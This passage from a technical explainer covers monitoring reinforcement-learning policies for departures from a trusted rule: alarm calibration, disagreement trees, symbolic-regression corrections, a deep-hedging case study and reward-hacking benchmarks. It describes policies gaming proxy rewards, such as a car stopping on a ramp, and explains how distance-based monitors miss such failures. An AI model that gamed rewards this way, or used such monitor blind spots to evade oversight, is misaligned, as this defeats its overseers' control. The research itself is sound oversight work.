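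Calibrating on whole runs is more practical. For each benign run, the overseer records the largest shortfall below the normal score for that stage of training, counting only shortfalls that lasted three checkpoints. The overseer then sets the alarm threshold at the largest of these values across all the runs. This accounts for the repeated checks and the correlation between neighbouring readings. With 29 independent benign runs, the overseer could be 95% confident that no more than 10% of future benign runs would set off the alarm, provided those runs used the same training setup.

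### When most alarms are false

In the earlier example with 20 bad checkpoints in 1,000, nearly three in four alarms were false. The share gets worse when bad checkpoints are rarer and the alarm is less accurate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 checkpoints are bad, and the alarm detects 80% of bad checkpoints but also goes off for 10% of healthy ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad checkpoints** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
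| **Healthy checkpoints** | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| **Total** | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 alarms are real, or about 7.5%. Detecting every real change would barely help, since 10 of 109 alarms would then be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would leave about 18 alarms, 8 of them real.

Such an alarm can still be useful. Checking the 107 flagged checkpoints would find 8 of the 10 bad ones, with about a ninth of the work of checking all 1,000. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look, not an automatic decision to discard the policy. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 16 checkpoints would fail both, and roughly 6 of them would be bad. A second fidelity score from the same checkpoint is unlikely to be independent, because the same churn could lower both scores. Testing the flagged policy against the true reward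 would be a better second check.

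## Finding where and why the policy departs from the rule

If rule agreement falls to 82%, an overseer knows that the policy and the starting rule choose different actions in 18% of test states, but not which states those are. Reading them one at a time would be slow, and a short description is easier to judge, such as "the policy pushes right when the pole leans right, even if the cart is already right of centre". Most methods for producing such descriptions were developed to compare classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so their results come mainly from updated prediction models rather than policies that began as a readable rule.

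### Fitting a tree to the disagreements

Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, present DeltaXplainer, a method that describes where two classifiers disagree. It needs only their outputs, so it can also compare a checkpoint with its starting rule:

1. Collect states. Rida and colleagues pool the two models' training data, and the equivalent here is to pool states from the rule's runs and the checkpoint's runs.
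2. Label each state 1 if the policy and the rule choose different actions, and 0 if they choose the same one.
3. Fit an ordinary decision tree to these labels, with a minimum number of states in each leaf.
4. Keep only the branches that end in "disagree", and merge the tests along each branch. For example, "lean above 1°, lean above 3°, lean below 10°" becomes "lean between 3° and 10°".

Suppose a cart-pole checkpoint has learned to push toward the lean whenever the pole leans more than three degrees, and otherwise mostly follows the one-line rule. The overseer labels 1,000 states, finds 180 disagreements and fits a tree with five leaves:

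| Leaf | States | Disagreements | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole more than 3° right, cart right of centre | 90 | 86 | Disagree |
| Pole more than 3° right, cart left of centre | 80 | 1 | Agree |
| Pole more than 3° left, cart left of centre | 84 | 80 | Disagree |
| Pole more than 3° left, cart right of centre | 76 | 2 | Agree |
| Pole within 3° of upright | 670 | 11 | Agree |

The policy departs from the rule in two regions. When the cart is right of centre and the pole leans right, the rule pushes left and the policy pushes right. These directions reverse when the cart is left of centre and the pole leans left. The policy and the rule disagree in 166 of the 174 states in these regions, so the description has 95% precision. It covers 166 of all 180 disagreements, which is 92% recall. The overseer should calculate both figures on held-out states. The change makes sense to anyone who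 knows how to balance a pole. Trained decision trees for this task can be as easy to read. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows one that moves left when the pole leans left and is turning left.

If there are only two actions, knowing that the policy disagrees with the rule tells you which action it takes, but with more actions the labels have to include the policy's choice. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, label each state with either "same as contrast", meaning the same action as a policy the reader already knows, or the new action.

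In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) argue that a tree fitted directly to disagreement labels doesn't show where the differences fall within each model's decision process. They instead fit a joint tree that copies both models at once, with the two copies sharing their upper tests and separating lower down. The joint tree described the differences with about 21 regions on average, compared with 337 when they fitted the two copies separately.

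A readable starting rule makes this easier because it is already a tree. The overseer can keep the rule's tests at the top and fit a small disagreement tree inside each leaf. In the cart example, the leaf "right of centre: move left" would gain the note "except when the pole leans more than three degrees right".

### Disagreements that a small tree misses

A leaf normally predicts disagreement only if more than half of its training states are disagreements. If the 180 disagreements were scattered evenly among the 1,000 states, any large region would contain about 18% disagreements, so every leaf would predict agreement. The tree would be right 82% of the time and find no disagreements.

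The tree can also miss a small cluster of disagreements. If each leaf must hold at least ten states, four disagreements near the end of the track will always share a leaf with at least six other states. If the policy agrees with the rule in those six, the leaf predicts agreement, even if the four disagreements are the ones that send the cart off the track. Weighting each disagreement by how much value it loses under the true reward would make harmful ones harder to miss.

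Rida and colleagues tested how much the pattern of disagreement matters. They trained one classifier on part of a data set and another on that part plus new data that they had altered. For electricity-price data, with at least 1% of the training examples in each leaf, the averages over ten runs were:

| Change to the new data | Regions found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift in some inputs | 7.5 | 86% | 82% |
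| Shuffled input values | 30.3 | 57% | 51% |
| Small random noise | 2.0 | 52% | 25% |

A larger tree didn't solve the problem. With no minimum leaf size, the tree produced about 550 regions on the shuffled data, but recall was still 51%. In the noise test, the tree classified 95% of examples correctly despite finding only a quarter of the disagreements, because the two classifiers rarely disagreed. When each leaf had to hold at least 25% of the examples, the method found no regions for either the noise or the shift, so an empty list of regions isn't evidence that two models agree.

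Some disagreements may have no compact description. On credit data, Haldar and colleagues compared two pairs of models that disagreed in 23% and 17% of cases. A directly fitted tree scored only 0.03 and 0.02 on F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The joint tree scored 0.19 and 0.10, and even a large, unreadable ensemble of trees scored only 0.14 and 0.05. Scattered disagreements in a policy may also just be churn.

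### Whether people can use the description

Describing how a policy differs from a rule isn't always easier to use than describing the whole policy. Narayanan and colleagues asked people to memorise a simple rule for moving through a maze: go up in one half, down in the other, and stay put if blocked. Participants then predicted a different policy's actions using one of two kinds of decision tree. One kind gave an action at every leaf, while in the other some leaves referred back to the memorised rule.

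The complete trees generally worked better than the lists of differences when they were the same size or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. Forgetting the rule doesn't explain this, since 98% of participants passed a recall test. But even the large trees had only nine or ten leaves, and the researchers excluded 36 of 87 people for failing the practice questions. A list of differences might help more when the complete tree has hundreds of leaves. For a small policy, it makes sense to give the reviewer both the complete tree and the list.

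Language models can also write the description. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) gave a language model examples of two classifiers' outputs and asked it to explain how they differed. Another language model then used the explanation and one classifier's outputs to predict the other's. For pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20–25% of cases, the predictions were up to 80% accurate, which isn't impressive because copying the first classifier's output every time would have been right in 75–80% of cases. Accuracy rose to 90% when the explaining model also received the structure of the trees, which is a clearer gain. These tests used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may do better.

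Another approach is to measure which inputs matter more after an update, as *Delta-Audit* (2025) does for classifiers. This could reveal that a policy has started to rely on the pole's angle, even if its disagreements with the rule don't form neat regions.

### Fitting a formula to the difference

When actions are numbers, a disagreement tree needs a tolerance, as Haldar and colleagues suggest, and this discards the size and direction of the difference. A formula can keep both:

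$$\pi_k(s) \approx \rho(s) + g(s).$$

The starting rule $\rho$ stays fixed, and symbolic regression searches for a short correction $g$ that matches the differences $\pi_k(s) - \rho(s)$.

Suppose the starting rule is the earlier formula for balancing a pole from its angle and turning speed, $10\theta + 2\omega$, and a checkpoint applies $10\theta + 2\omega + 0.5x$. The correction, $0.5x$, shows that the policy now pushes harder to the right as the cart moves right. This could carry the cart off the track, so it deserves a closer look.

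The search is also easier because it doesn't have to rediscover the rule. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026) gives this as a reason for fitting only a correction to a known formula for chain molecules.

This works well only if the policy still builds on the rule. If training had replaced the rule with $4x$, the correction would be $4x - 10\theta - 2\omega$, which is longer than the new policy. Comparing the lengths of the best correction and the best complete formula at the same accuracy is therefore another way to tell an amended rule from a replacement.

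### A trained hedger and the Black-Scholes rule

The most detailed example comes from finance. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) trained policies to manage the risk of stock-index options, then used formulas to describe how the policies differed from a standard rule.

A call option gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike. A call on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, generally gains value when the index rises and loses value when it falls. A holder who wants to cancel this risk can *hedge* by selling the index short, which makes money when the index falls.

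The option's *delta* is the amount its price changes for each one-point change in the index. If delta is 0.5, a ten-point fall in the index reduces the option's value by about 5, and a short position of half a unit of the index earns 5, so the two roughly cancel. The Black-Scholes formula calculates delta from the index level, the strike, the time remaining, interest rates, dividends and volatility (how much the index fluctuates). Traders often use *implied volatility*, the volatility at which the formula gives the option's current market price.

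Zernikov trained the policies with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. The policy's daily inputs were the index level relative to the strike (adjusted for interest and dividends), the time remaining, its current hedge and the implied volatility, but not delta. Its output was the amount of the index to sell short.

These agents trained from scratch, so Black-Scholes is a reference rule and not their starting point. The study also compares the rule with finished policies, not training checkpoints, so it can show what a departure from a readable rule means in practice but not how one develops.

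The hedging network in *Enhancing Black-Scholes Delta Hedging via Deep Learning* (Qiao and Wan, 2024) is a closer match for a policy built on a rule, because it learns only a correction to the Black-Scholes delta. Near an option's expiry, the right hedge can jump between nothing and a full unit as the index crosses the strike. The Black-Scholes delta makes the same jump, so the difference between them is smoother and easier to learn. With three years of data, this network hedged about as well as one that learned the whole hedge from ten years of data. However, it was trained without reinforcement learning, by minimising the error over a single period on recorded price changes.

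Zernikov tested each policy only on data from after its training period, a method called *walk-forward* testing. The test years ran from 2015 to 2023. For the 2020 test, for example, Zernikov trained on data up to 2018 and used 2019 to select a model. Each test episode followed one option for 21 trading days, with a new hedge every day. The policy and Black-Scholes hedged the same options at the same prices, with no trading costs. The number of test episodes ranged from 75 in 2015 to 759 in 2022.

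The day's profit, or loss if negative, is

$$C_{t+1} - C_t - \delta_t\,(S_{t+1} - S_t),$$

where $C$ is the option's price, $S$ is the index level and $\delta_t$ is the size of the short position. The reward is 0.3 on any day without a loss and falls in proportion to the loss on other days. A large profit earns no more than breaking even, and a profit on Tuesday doesn't make up for a loss on Monday. Other measures of risk can therefore rank the same hedge differently.

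### Why the policies hedged less

In every test year, the policies sold less of the index short on average than Black-Scholes would have. The average gap in delta ranged from −0.009 in 2017 to −0.052 in 2020. The policies hedged less on more than half the days in every year, and on more than three-quarters of days in seven of the nine years. The gap was largest when implied volatility was high or the index was below the strike. When the index was far above the strike, the policies sometimes hedged more than Black-Scholes.

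The likely cause is that implied volatility often rises when the index falls. Higher volatility makes an option more valuable, which partly offsets the fall in its price. In the earlier example, a ten-point fall in the index might reduce the option's value by 4 instead of 5, so a short position of 0.4 would be enough. A position of 0.5 would be too large and lose money when the index rose and volatility fell.

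Hull and White (2017), in *Optimal delta hedging for options*, had already studied this effect and modelled the delta that minimises the variance of a trader's position. In a simplified one-step version, which Zernikov gives, the best hedge is

$$\Delta^{BS} + \nu\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(d\sigma, dS)}{\operatorname{Var}(dS)}.$$

Here $\Delta^{BS}$ is the Black-Scholes delta, $\nu$ is how much the option's price rises with implied volatility $\sigma$, and the fraction is how much volatility typically changes for each point the index moves. Because volatility tends to fall when the index rises, the second term is usually negative, and in the example it is −0.1.

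The daily losses fit this explanation. The largest share of Black-Scholes losses (42%) came on days when the index and option rose while implied volatility fell, when a full-sized short position loses too much. The largest share of the policies' losses (41%) came on days when all three fell. By hedging less, the policies accepted more risk on those days in exchange for less when the market rose.

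However, volatility doesn't explain everything the policies learned. When Zernikov tested a simple correction similar to Hull and White's, it beat Black-Scholes in several years, but on average it had higher downside variance than the trained policies.

### The same departure in good and bad years

The table compares the policies with Black-Scholes. Downside variance measures the spread of bad outcomes at the end of an episode, while ordinary variance also counts unusually good outcomes. The percentages are converted from Zernikov's log ratios, and bold marks performance differences statistically significant at the 5% level. For scale, a policy can earn a reward of at most about 6 in an episode.

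| Year | Average gap in delta | Reward difference | Downside variance | Ordinary variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −0.036 | **+1.95** | **−55%** | −16% |
| 2016 | −0.035 | **+1.30** | **−35%** | −3% |
| 2017 | −0.009 | **+0.41** | **−15%** | +21% |
| 2018 | −0.026 | +0.52 | −37% | +1% |
| 2019 | −0.027 | **+1.21** | **−43%** | −17% |
| 2020 | −0.052 | −0.50 | **−49%** | −1% |
| 2021 | −0.033 | **+1.67** | **−36%** | +15% |
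| 2022 | −0.045 | **−1.91** | −6% | −11% |
| 2023 | −0.019 | +0.10 | **−15%** | **+69%** |

In 2022, the index fell by 19.9%. The index and the option both lost value on 54.7% of days, the highest share in any test year. Increases in implied volatility offset only 7.9% of the option losses caused by the falling index, so the policy's smaller short position was no longer enough to cover the option's losses. On days when both fell, the policy recovered about 92% of the option's average loss, while Black-Scholes recovered about 101%. The policy earned 5.47 fewer units of reward per episode than Black-Scholes on those days and 3.56 more on other days. Policies from two more training runs with different random seeds also earned significantly less reward than Black-Scholes in 2022.

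The problem in 2023 was different. Index movements alone explained 85.8% of the changes in option prices, more than in any other test year, and the usual link between the index and implied volatility almost disappeared, so Black-Scholes was an unusually precise hedge. The policy still hedged less than Black-Scholes, which left it with some exposure to the rising index and increased its ordinary variance by 69%.

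In 2023, much of the policy's extra variance came from unusually large profits, and downside variance fell. The increase was also large partly because the Black-Scholes variance was so small. An owner who wanted steady results would still have reason to prefer Black-Scholes that year, but one who cared only about losses might prefer the policy.

The size of the gap didn't reliably show whether the departure was safe. The gap was −0.036 in 2015, when the policy gained the most reward, and −0.045 in 2022, when it lost the most. An alarm set at 0.04 would have flagged 2020 and 2022, the only two years in which the policy earned less reward than Black-Scholes. That pattern may be useful, but nine years is very little evidence, and the loss of reward in 2020 wasn't statistically significant. The same alarm would have missed 2023, which had the second-smallest gap and by far the largest increase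 in ordinary variance.

### What the formulas kept

Zernikov then looked for a formula for the difference between each policy and Black-Scholes:

$$\text{hedge} = \operatorname{clip}\big(\Delta^{BS} + g(m, \tau, \sigma),\ 0,\ 1\big).$$

Here $m$ is the adjusted index level divided by the strike, $\tau$ is the time remaining, and clip keeps the hedge between 0 and 1. The searches used states from the training period and some artificial ones. Some searches fitted the policy's raw corrections and others fitted a smoothed version. Zernikov chose the shortest formula whose error in the validation year was within 10% of the lowest.

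The formula for 2016 was

$$g = \sigma\,(e^m - 2.949).$$

When the index is at the strike ($m = 1$) and implied volatility is 20%, the correction is $0.2 \times (2.718 - 2.949)$, or about −0.046. A Black-Scholes delta of 0.50 would become 0.454. The correction shrinks toward zero as the index rises above the strike and becomes positive once $m$ passes about 1.08. The 2017 formula was even simpler, $m - 1.045$. A risk manager could check either formula by hand, but not the original network.

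On average, the formulas' hedges differed from the policies' by 0.021, with a correlation of 0.995. The correlation is high partly because the policy and the formula both stay close to the Black-Scholes delta. The average gap between the policies and Black-Scholes was only about 0.031, although positive and negative differences partly cancel in that figure. In 2017, the formula's average error was 0.036, four times that year's average gap. An overseer should therefore measure how well a formula predicts the policy's departure from the rule, as well as the whole action.

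Even so, the formulas kept most of the policies' advantages when Zernikov used them to trade:

| Compared with Black-Scholes | Policies | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward difference | +0.53 | +1.13 |
| Years with significantly better / worse reward | 5 / 1 | 6 / 1 |
| Years with significantly better / worse downside variance | 7 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| Years with significantly better / worse ordinary variance | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

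The formulas also had the same failures as the policies, losing reward in 2022 and having higher ordinary variance in 2023. In 2022, the formula earned 2.38 less reward than Black-Scholes, while the policy earned 1.91 less. The formulas' higher average reward also shows that they weren't exact copies of the policies. Smoothing probably explains part of the improvement, since smoothed versions of the policies also earned more reward on average.

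### Which conditions to watch

The explanation of the departure gives an overseer something more specific to monitor than the size of the departure. The smaller hedge helps when volatility rises as the index falls, offsetting part of the option's loss. So the overseer could track how much of the loss is offset, and how often the index and the option fall together. Both measures were unfavourable in 2022. To catch the problem in 2023, the overseer could track how closely changes in the index and implied volatility are related.

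These checks have to come from outside the policy. Its inputs include the current level of implied volatility, but not how volatility has been moving with the index, so it can't directly detect when that relationship has weakened. The formulas have the same limitation. Zernikov tried separate 2022 formulas for different ranges of $m$, but they still earned significantly less reward than Black-Scholes.

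Zernikov identified these market conditions by analysing the test years afterwards. An overseer would have to set thresholds in advance, and Zernikov didn't test whether an alarm based on them would have gone off early enough in 2022 to prevent most of the losses.

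## Whether distance from a trusted policy predicts failure in control tasks

Departures of similar size helped Zernikov's hedging policies in one year and hurt them in another. But nine test years in one market can't settle whether distance from a reference policy predicts failure in general. Simulators allow a better test because researchers can train as many policies as they want and measure the true reward of each.

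The ideal experiment would start training from a readable rule, record the policy's agreement with that rule at every checkpoint, and check whether agreement falls before the true reward does. Nobody appears to have published one, though a few studies come close. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) tracked a cybersecurity agent through training and found that its policy became almost deterministic before its performance collapsed. That change came early enough to serve as a warning, but the agent had no starting rule, and the study measured the randomness of its actions. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured fidelity, but only for a finished policy. In *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), fine-tuned language agents agreed closely with a reference policy, but agreement alone couldn't show whether an agent withdrew only from invalid work or withdrew too readily.

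The best evidence therefore comes from simulated control tasks in which researchers measured distance from a trusted or base policy.

### The car that stopped on the ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulators: road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on these proxies, mainly varying network size. Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward, and four of those drops were sudden.

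In one traffic task, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a highway. The policy controls some of the cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop their car on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed, because cars on the highway far outnumber those on the ramp, but it made the average commute much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

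In the epidemic task, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before there were clear signs of infection. Acting early kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but would have been hard to defend to the public.

Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes in behaviour phase transitions. An overseer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have expected the larger ones to merge too. Checking the correlation between the proxy and true rewards wouldn't have reliably warned the overseer either, since hacking occurred even in tasks where the two were strongly correlated.

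These jumps appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, so they don't show whether a single network changes suddenly or gradually during training. The nearest evidence comes from Riverraid, where more training at first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. Pan and colleagues didn't report how far the policy moved from a reference during that training.

### Ranking policies by their distance

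Pan and colleagues turned the traffic and epidemic policies into a benchmark called Polynomaly. A detector receives one trusted policy that people have checked and found acceptable but not optimal, and must identify the problematic policies without seeing the true reward. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized neural networks, and the one for the task in which cars stopped on the ramp had a single hidden layer of four units.

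The detectors work as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy, five times in the traffic tasks or 32 times in the epidemic task.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the epidemic, compare its action probabilities with the ones the trusted policy would give in the same state.
3. Measure the gap with Jensen-Shannon divergence or Hellinger distance.
4. Summarise the gaps as a mean or a range, and use the result as the policy's anomaly score.

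The percentages below are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
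| Highway merge, speed counted only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Mean Hellinger distance reached 88.9% on the bottleneck task but only 55.4% on the task that produced the stopped cars. Mean Jensen-Shannon divergence did slightly worse than guessing on the epidemic task. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and an overseer could not tell from these results which detector to trust on a new task.

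Distance predicted failure to some extent. The five tasks contain 265 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy from the same task. Mean Jensen-Shannon ranked 63% of these pairs correctly, mean Hellinger 66%, and the range of Hellinger 71%.

The range did best on the two tasks where the means did worst. This may be because a bad policy can differ sharply from the trusted one at a few decisive moments and hardly at all otherwise, so averaging over the run hides the difference. An epidemic policy that imposes restrictions too early could be an example. Pan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the range did worse than the means on the other three tasks.

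They also report each detector's highest F1 score across alarm thresholds, and some of these scores overstate how well the detectors work. On the first task, all three reached 0.824, but an alarm that flagged all ten policies would score the same, because seven of them were problematic (70% precision and 100% recall).

The benchmark is small, with 74 policies. Only three policies were acceptable at the bottleneck, so the 88.9% means that 24 of 27 pairs were in the right order. Random scores would do at least that well about 3% of the time. One author labelled every policy by comparing its true reward with the others' rewards. The benchmark leaves out the policies this author found ambiguous, which a real overseer would also have to judge.

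The Polynomaly policies also didn't start from the trusted policy. Separately trained networks can behave differently for reasons unrelated to failure, as Hussing and colleagues found with different random seeds. Distance might predict failure better among checkpoints trained from the same starting rule, but Polynomaly can't test this.

### Failure as doing worse than the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues (ICLR 2025) used three of the same simulators to study whether keeping a policy near a base policy prevents reward hacking. Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks their real goal in the behaviour they have in mind. Among ordinary human drivers, for example, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The paper therefore calls a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation, $r$, with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. It defines reward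 hacking as a policy trained on such a proxy earning less true reward than the base policy.

If the base policy is a readable starting rule, the definition gives an overseer a clear threshold, since training has failed if the owner would have been better off keeping the rule. But this threshold is lenient when the rule is poor. A cart-pole policy that keeps the pole up but shakes its fragile cargo might still beat the one-line rule, which drops the pole within seconds, in which case the definition wouldn't count the policy as hacking.

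The definition also depends on what the owner wants, which distance doesn't measure. In the insulin simulator, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse. The same policy could be a failure in one study and a success in the other, even though its distance from any base policy would be the same in both.

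### A lower bound on the true reward

Under this definition, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}}{r}.$$

The terms are as follows:

- $G_{\text{true}}$ is the trained policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, which the overseer wants to know but can't observe during training.
- $G$ is its gain in proxy reward, which is easy to observe.
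- Each gain is a difference in discounted return, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that it is on the scale of a single step's reward. Dividing it by the standard deviation of that reward, across the states and actions the base policy visits, puts both gains on the same scale.
- $D$ is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the trained policy and the base policy.
- $1-r^2$ is the share of the proxy's variation, under the base policy, that a linear fit to the true reward leaves unexplained. If $r = 1$, the divergence costs nothing.
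- Dividing by $r$ converts what is left into units of true reward.

Suppose $r$ is 0.8, the proxy has gained 1.5 standard deviations and the divergence is 4. The square root is $\sqrt{0.36 \times 4} = 1.2$, so the true reward has risen by at least $(1.5-1.2)/0.8$, or 0.375 standard deviations. With a divergence of 9 and the same proxy gain, the lower bound would be −0.375, so the true reward might still have risen, but the bound would no longer guarantee it.

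The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Subtracting $r$ times the true reward from the proxy then leaves the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has variance $1-r^2$. A policy can raise the average of this remainder only by visiting different states and actions. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the increase is at most the square root of the product of this variance and the chi-squared divergence. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

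An overseer can take a positive value of the bound as proof that the policy beats the base policy, provided that the estimates of $r$ and the divergence are right, but a negative value doesn't prove that the policy is worse. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any $r$ between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero. Estimating $r$ also requires measuring the true reward on some of the base policy's behaviour, but only once if the base policy is frozen.

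A crisp starting rule causes the same difficulty here as with KL divergence. If the trained policy takes even one action that the rule never would, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The overseer could soften the rule in the same way or, if both rewards depend only on the state, use a version of the bound that compares only the states visited. That version doesn't require the actions to match, but it still gives no guarantee if the trained policy enters states that the rule never reaches.

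### Why small action differences guarantee nothing

Most measures an overseer would try first, including rule agreement, compare actions state by state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising such differences can't provide a similar guarantee. Their proof covers every f-divergence, a family that includes KL, chi-squared, total variation and Jensen-Shannon, and any penalty that increases with the divergence. For each case, they construct a problem in which a policy beats the base policy on the penalised proxy but earns less true reward.

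Like the earlier staircase, their construction has a one-way exit. It leads from a state that is good under the true reward and bad under the proxy to one where the opposite holds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy takes the exit 1% of the time and the new policy takes it 2% of the time. If $r$ is 0.5, the true reward falls by 0.083 standard deviations and the proxy rises by the same amount. With a discount factor of 0.999, the exit probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2%. The two policies' action probabilities are then ten times closer, but the loss of true reward is the same because the policy has more time to take the exit.

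Both policies prefer to stay, so rule agreement is 100% throughout and no threshold on it would catch the loss. The proof shows only that such problems exist, not that they are common. But something similar happened in the insulin simulator. A policy whose actions were close to the base policy's tended to give slightly less insulin, because the proxy penalized insulin use. The patient's glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

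### Policies that began as copies of a controller

These experiments come closer to starting from a readable rule than Polynomaly does. In the traffic task, the base policy is a network trained to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving in which a car goes as fast as it can but slows down when it gets too close to the one in front. In the insulin task, the base policy imitates a PID controller tuned by the simulator's original designers, which sets the dose from the current error in glucose, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. In the epidemic task, the base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used.

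In all three tasks, reinforcement learning then started from the base policy, so the traffic and insulin policies began as copies of a written rule. However, Laidlaw and colleagues measured distance from the copy rather than from the rule itself, and they didn't track how well the rule still described the policy.

During training, the researchers subtracted a penalty for distance from the trusted policy from the proxy reward, and they tried many penalty strengths. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, so −47.6 is better than −72.6.

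| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Action chi-squared penalty | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| State occupancy chi-squared penalty | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
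| True reward (impossible in practice) | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the insulin policy did about eight times worse than the base policy, which was copied from a controller. The action penalty prevented that decline but didn't improve on the base policy. The state-action occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In traffic, the action penalty worked nearly as well as the best occupancy penalty, so action distances aren't weak in every task.

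The results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty. With the action penalty in the insulin task, doubling one weak setting raised the median from −580.7 to −94.2. With the state-action occupancy penalty, a setting five times stronger than the best one gave −113.3, well below the base policy. Pulling a policy harder toward a good controller can therefore make it worse, perhaps because the policy then learns mainly to optimise the penalty.

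### Preventing a failure and predicting one

Laidlaw and colleagues provide good evidence that an occupancy penalty, which makes the policy less likely to move far from the base policy during training, can prevent reward hacking. This doesn't establish that a monitor, which leaves training unchanged, can use distance to detect when a policy is going wrong. Even if every policy near the base policy is safe, many distant ones may be safe too, and the monitor would flag them all.

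In the epidemic task, the policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, while the best result with any penalty was about −10. Such a large improvement probably requires behaviour quite unlike the base policy's, so a distance alarm might well flag the best policy in the experiment.

Pan and colleagues tested monitors and found that differences in actions only sometimes help separate bad policies from acceptable ones. They tested finished policies, so the results don't show how early a warning would come. They also didn't try occupancy distance, which looks more promising given later work. The traffic and insulin tasks would be well suited to testing both. Researchers could train without a penalty from the copied controller, save checkpoints, and record rule agreement, occupancy distance and true reward for each.

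*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for six detectors combined. One detector compares a policy's action sequences with a model of normal behaviour, but two others need the true reward, so the combined figures don't show how well a distance measure would perform alone.

Two systems monitor robot policies already in use, but neither uses a starting rule. The Sentinel system in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tracks erratic changes in a policy's action probabilities over time to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. *AEGIS* (2026) predicts failures from a policy's internal activations and hands control to a stronger policy on the steps it flags. Its early predictions had an AUROC of 0.764, but the paper treats this only as a precondition,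 because an accurate prediction is useless if nothing can be done in time.

Any monitor is also limited in what it can learn from training data alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that when language models train on feedback from a flawed automatic checker, even a complete record of training can't reveal which answers are correct. A trusted policy helps because people have checked its behaviour, which adds information from outside that record. But those checks don't cover anything the new policy does that the trusted one never did.

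### When the distance estimate is wrong, or the base policy is weak

Later work on the same simulators found problems with both the distance estimate and the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, re-examined the classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues used to estimate occupancy distance. The classifier received only a few updates in each training round, so it fitted the data poorly, and the penalised policies still reached states and actions that the base policy rarely or never visited. Training the classifier longer reduced these visits significantly.

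A monitor built on the same classifier would have the same weakness, because an undertrained classifier can greatly underestimate the distance. Even after the extra training, the classifier detected no unvisited states or actions in the epidemic and insulin tasks. Liu and colleagues caution that it might have missed rare events.

They also derive a tighter bound by asking how bad the true reward could be, given its correlation with the proxy. If $G$ is again the proxy gain and $D$ the divergence, the gain in true reward is at least

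$$rG - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(D - G^2)}.$$

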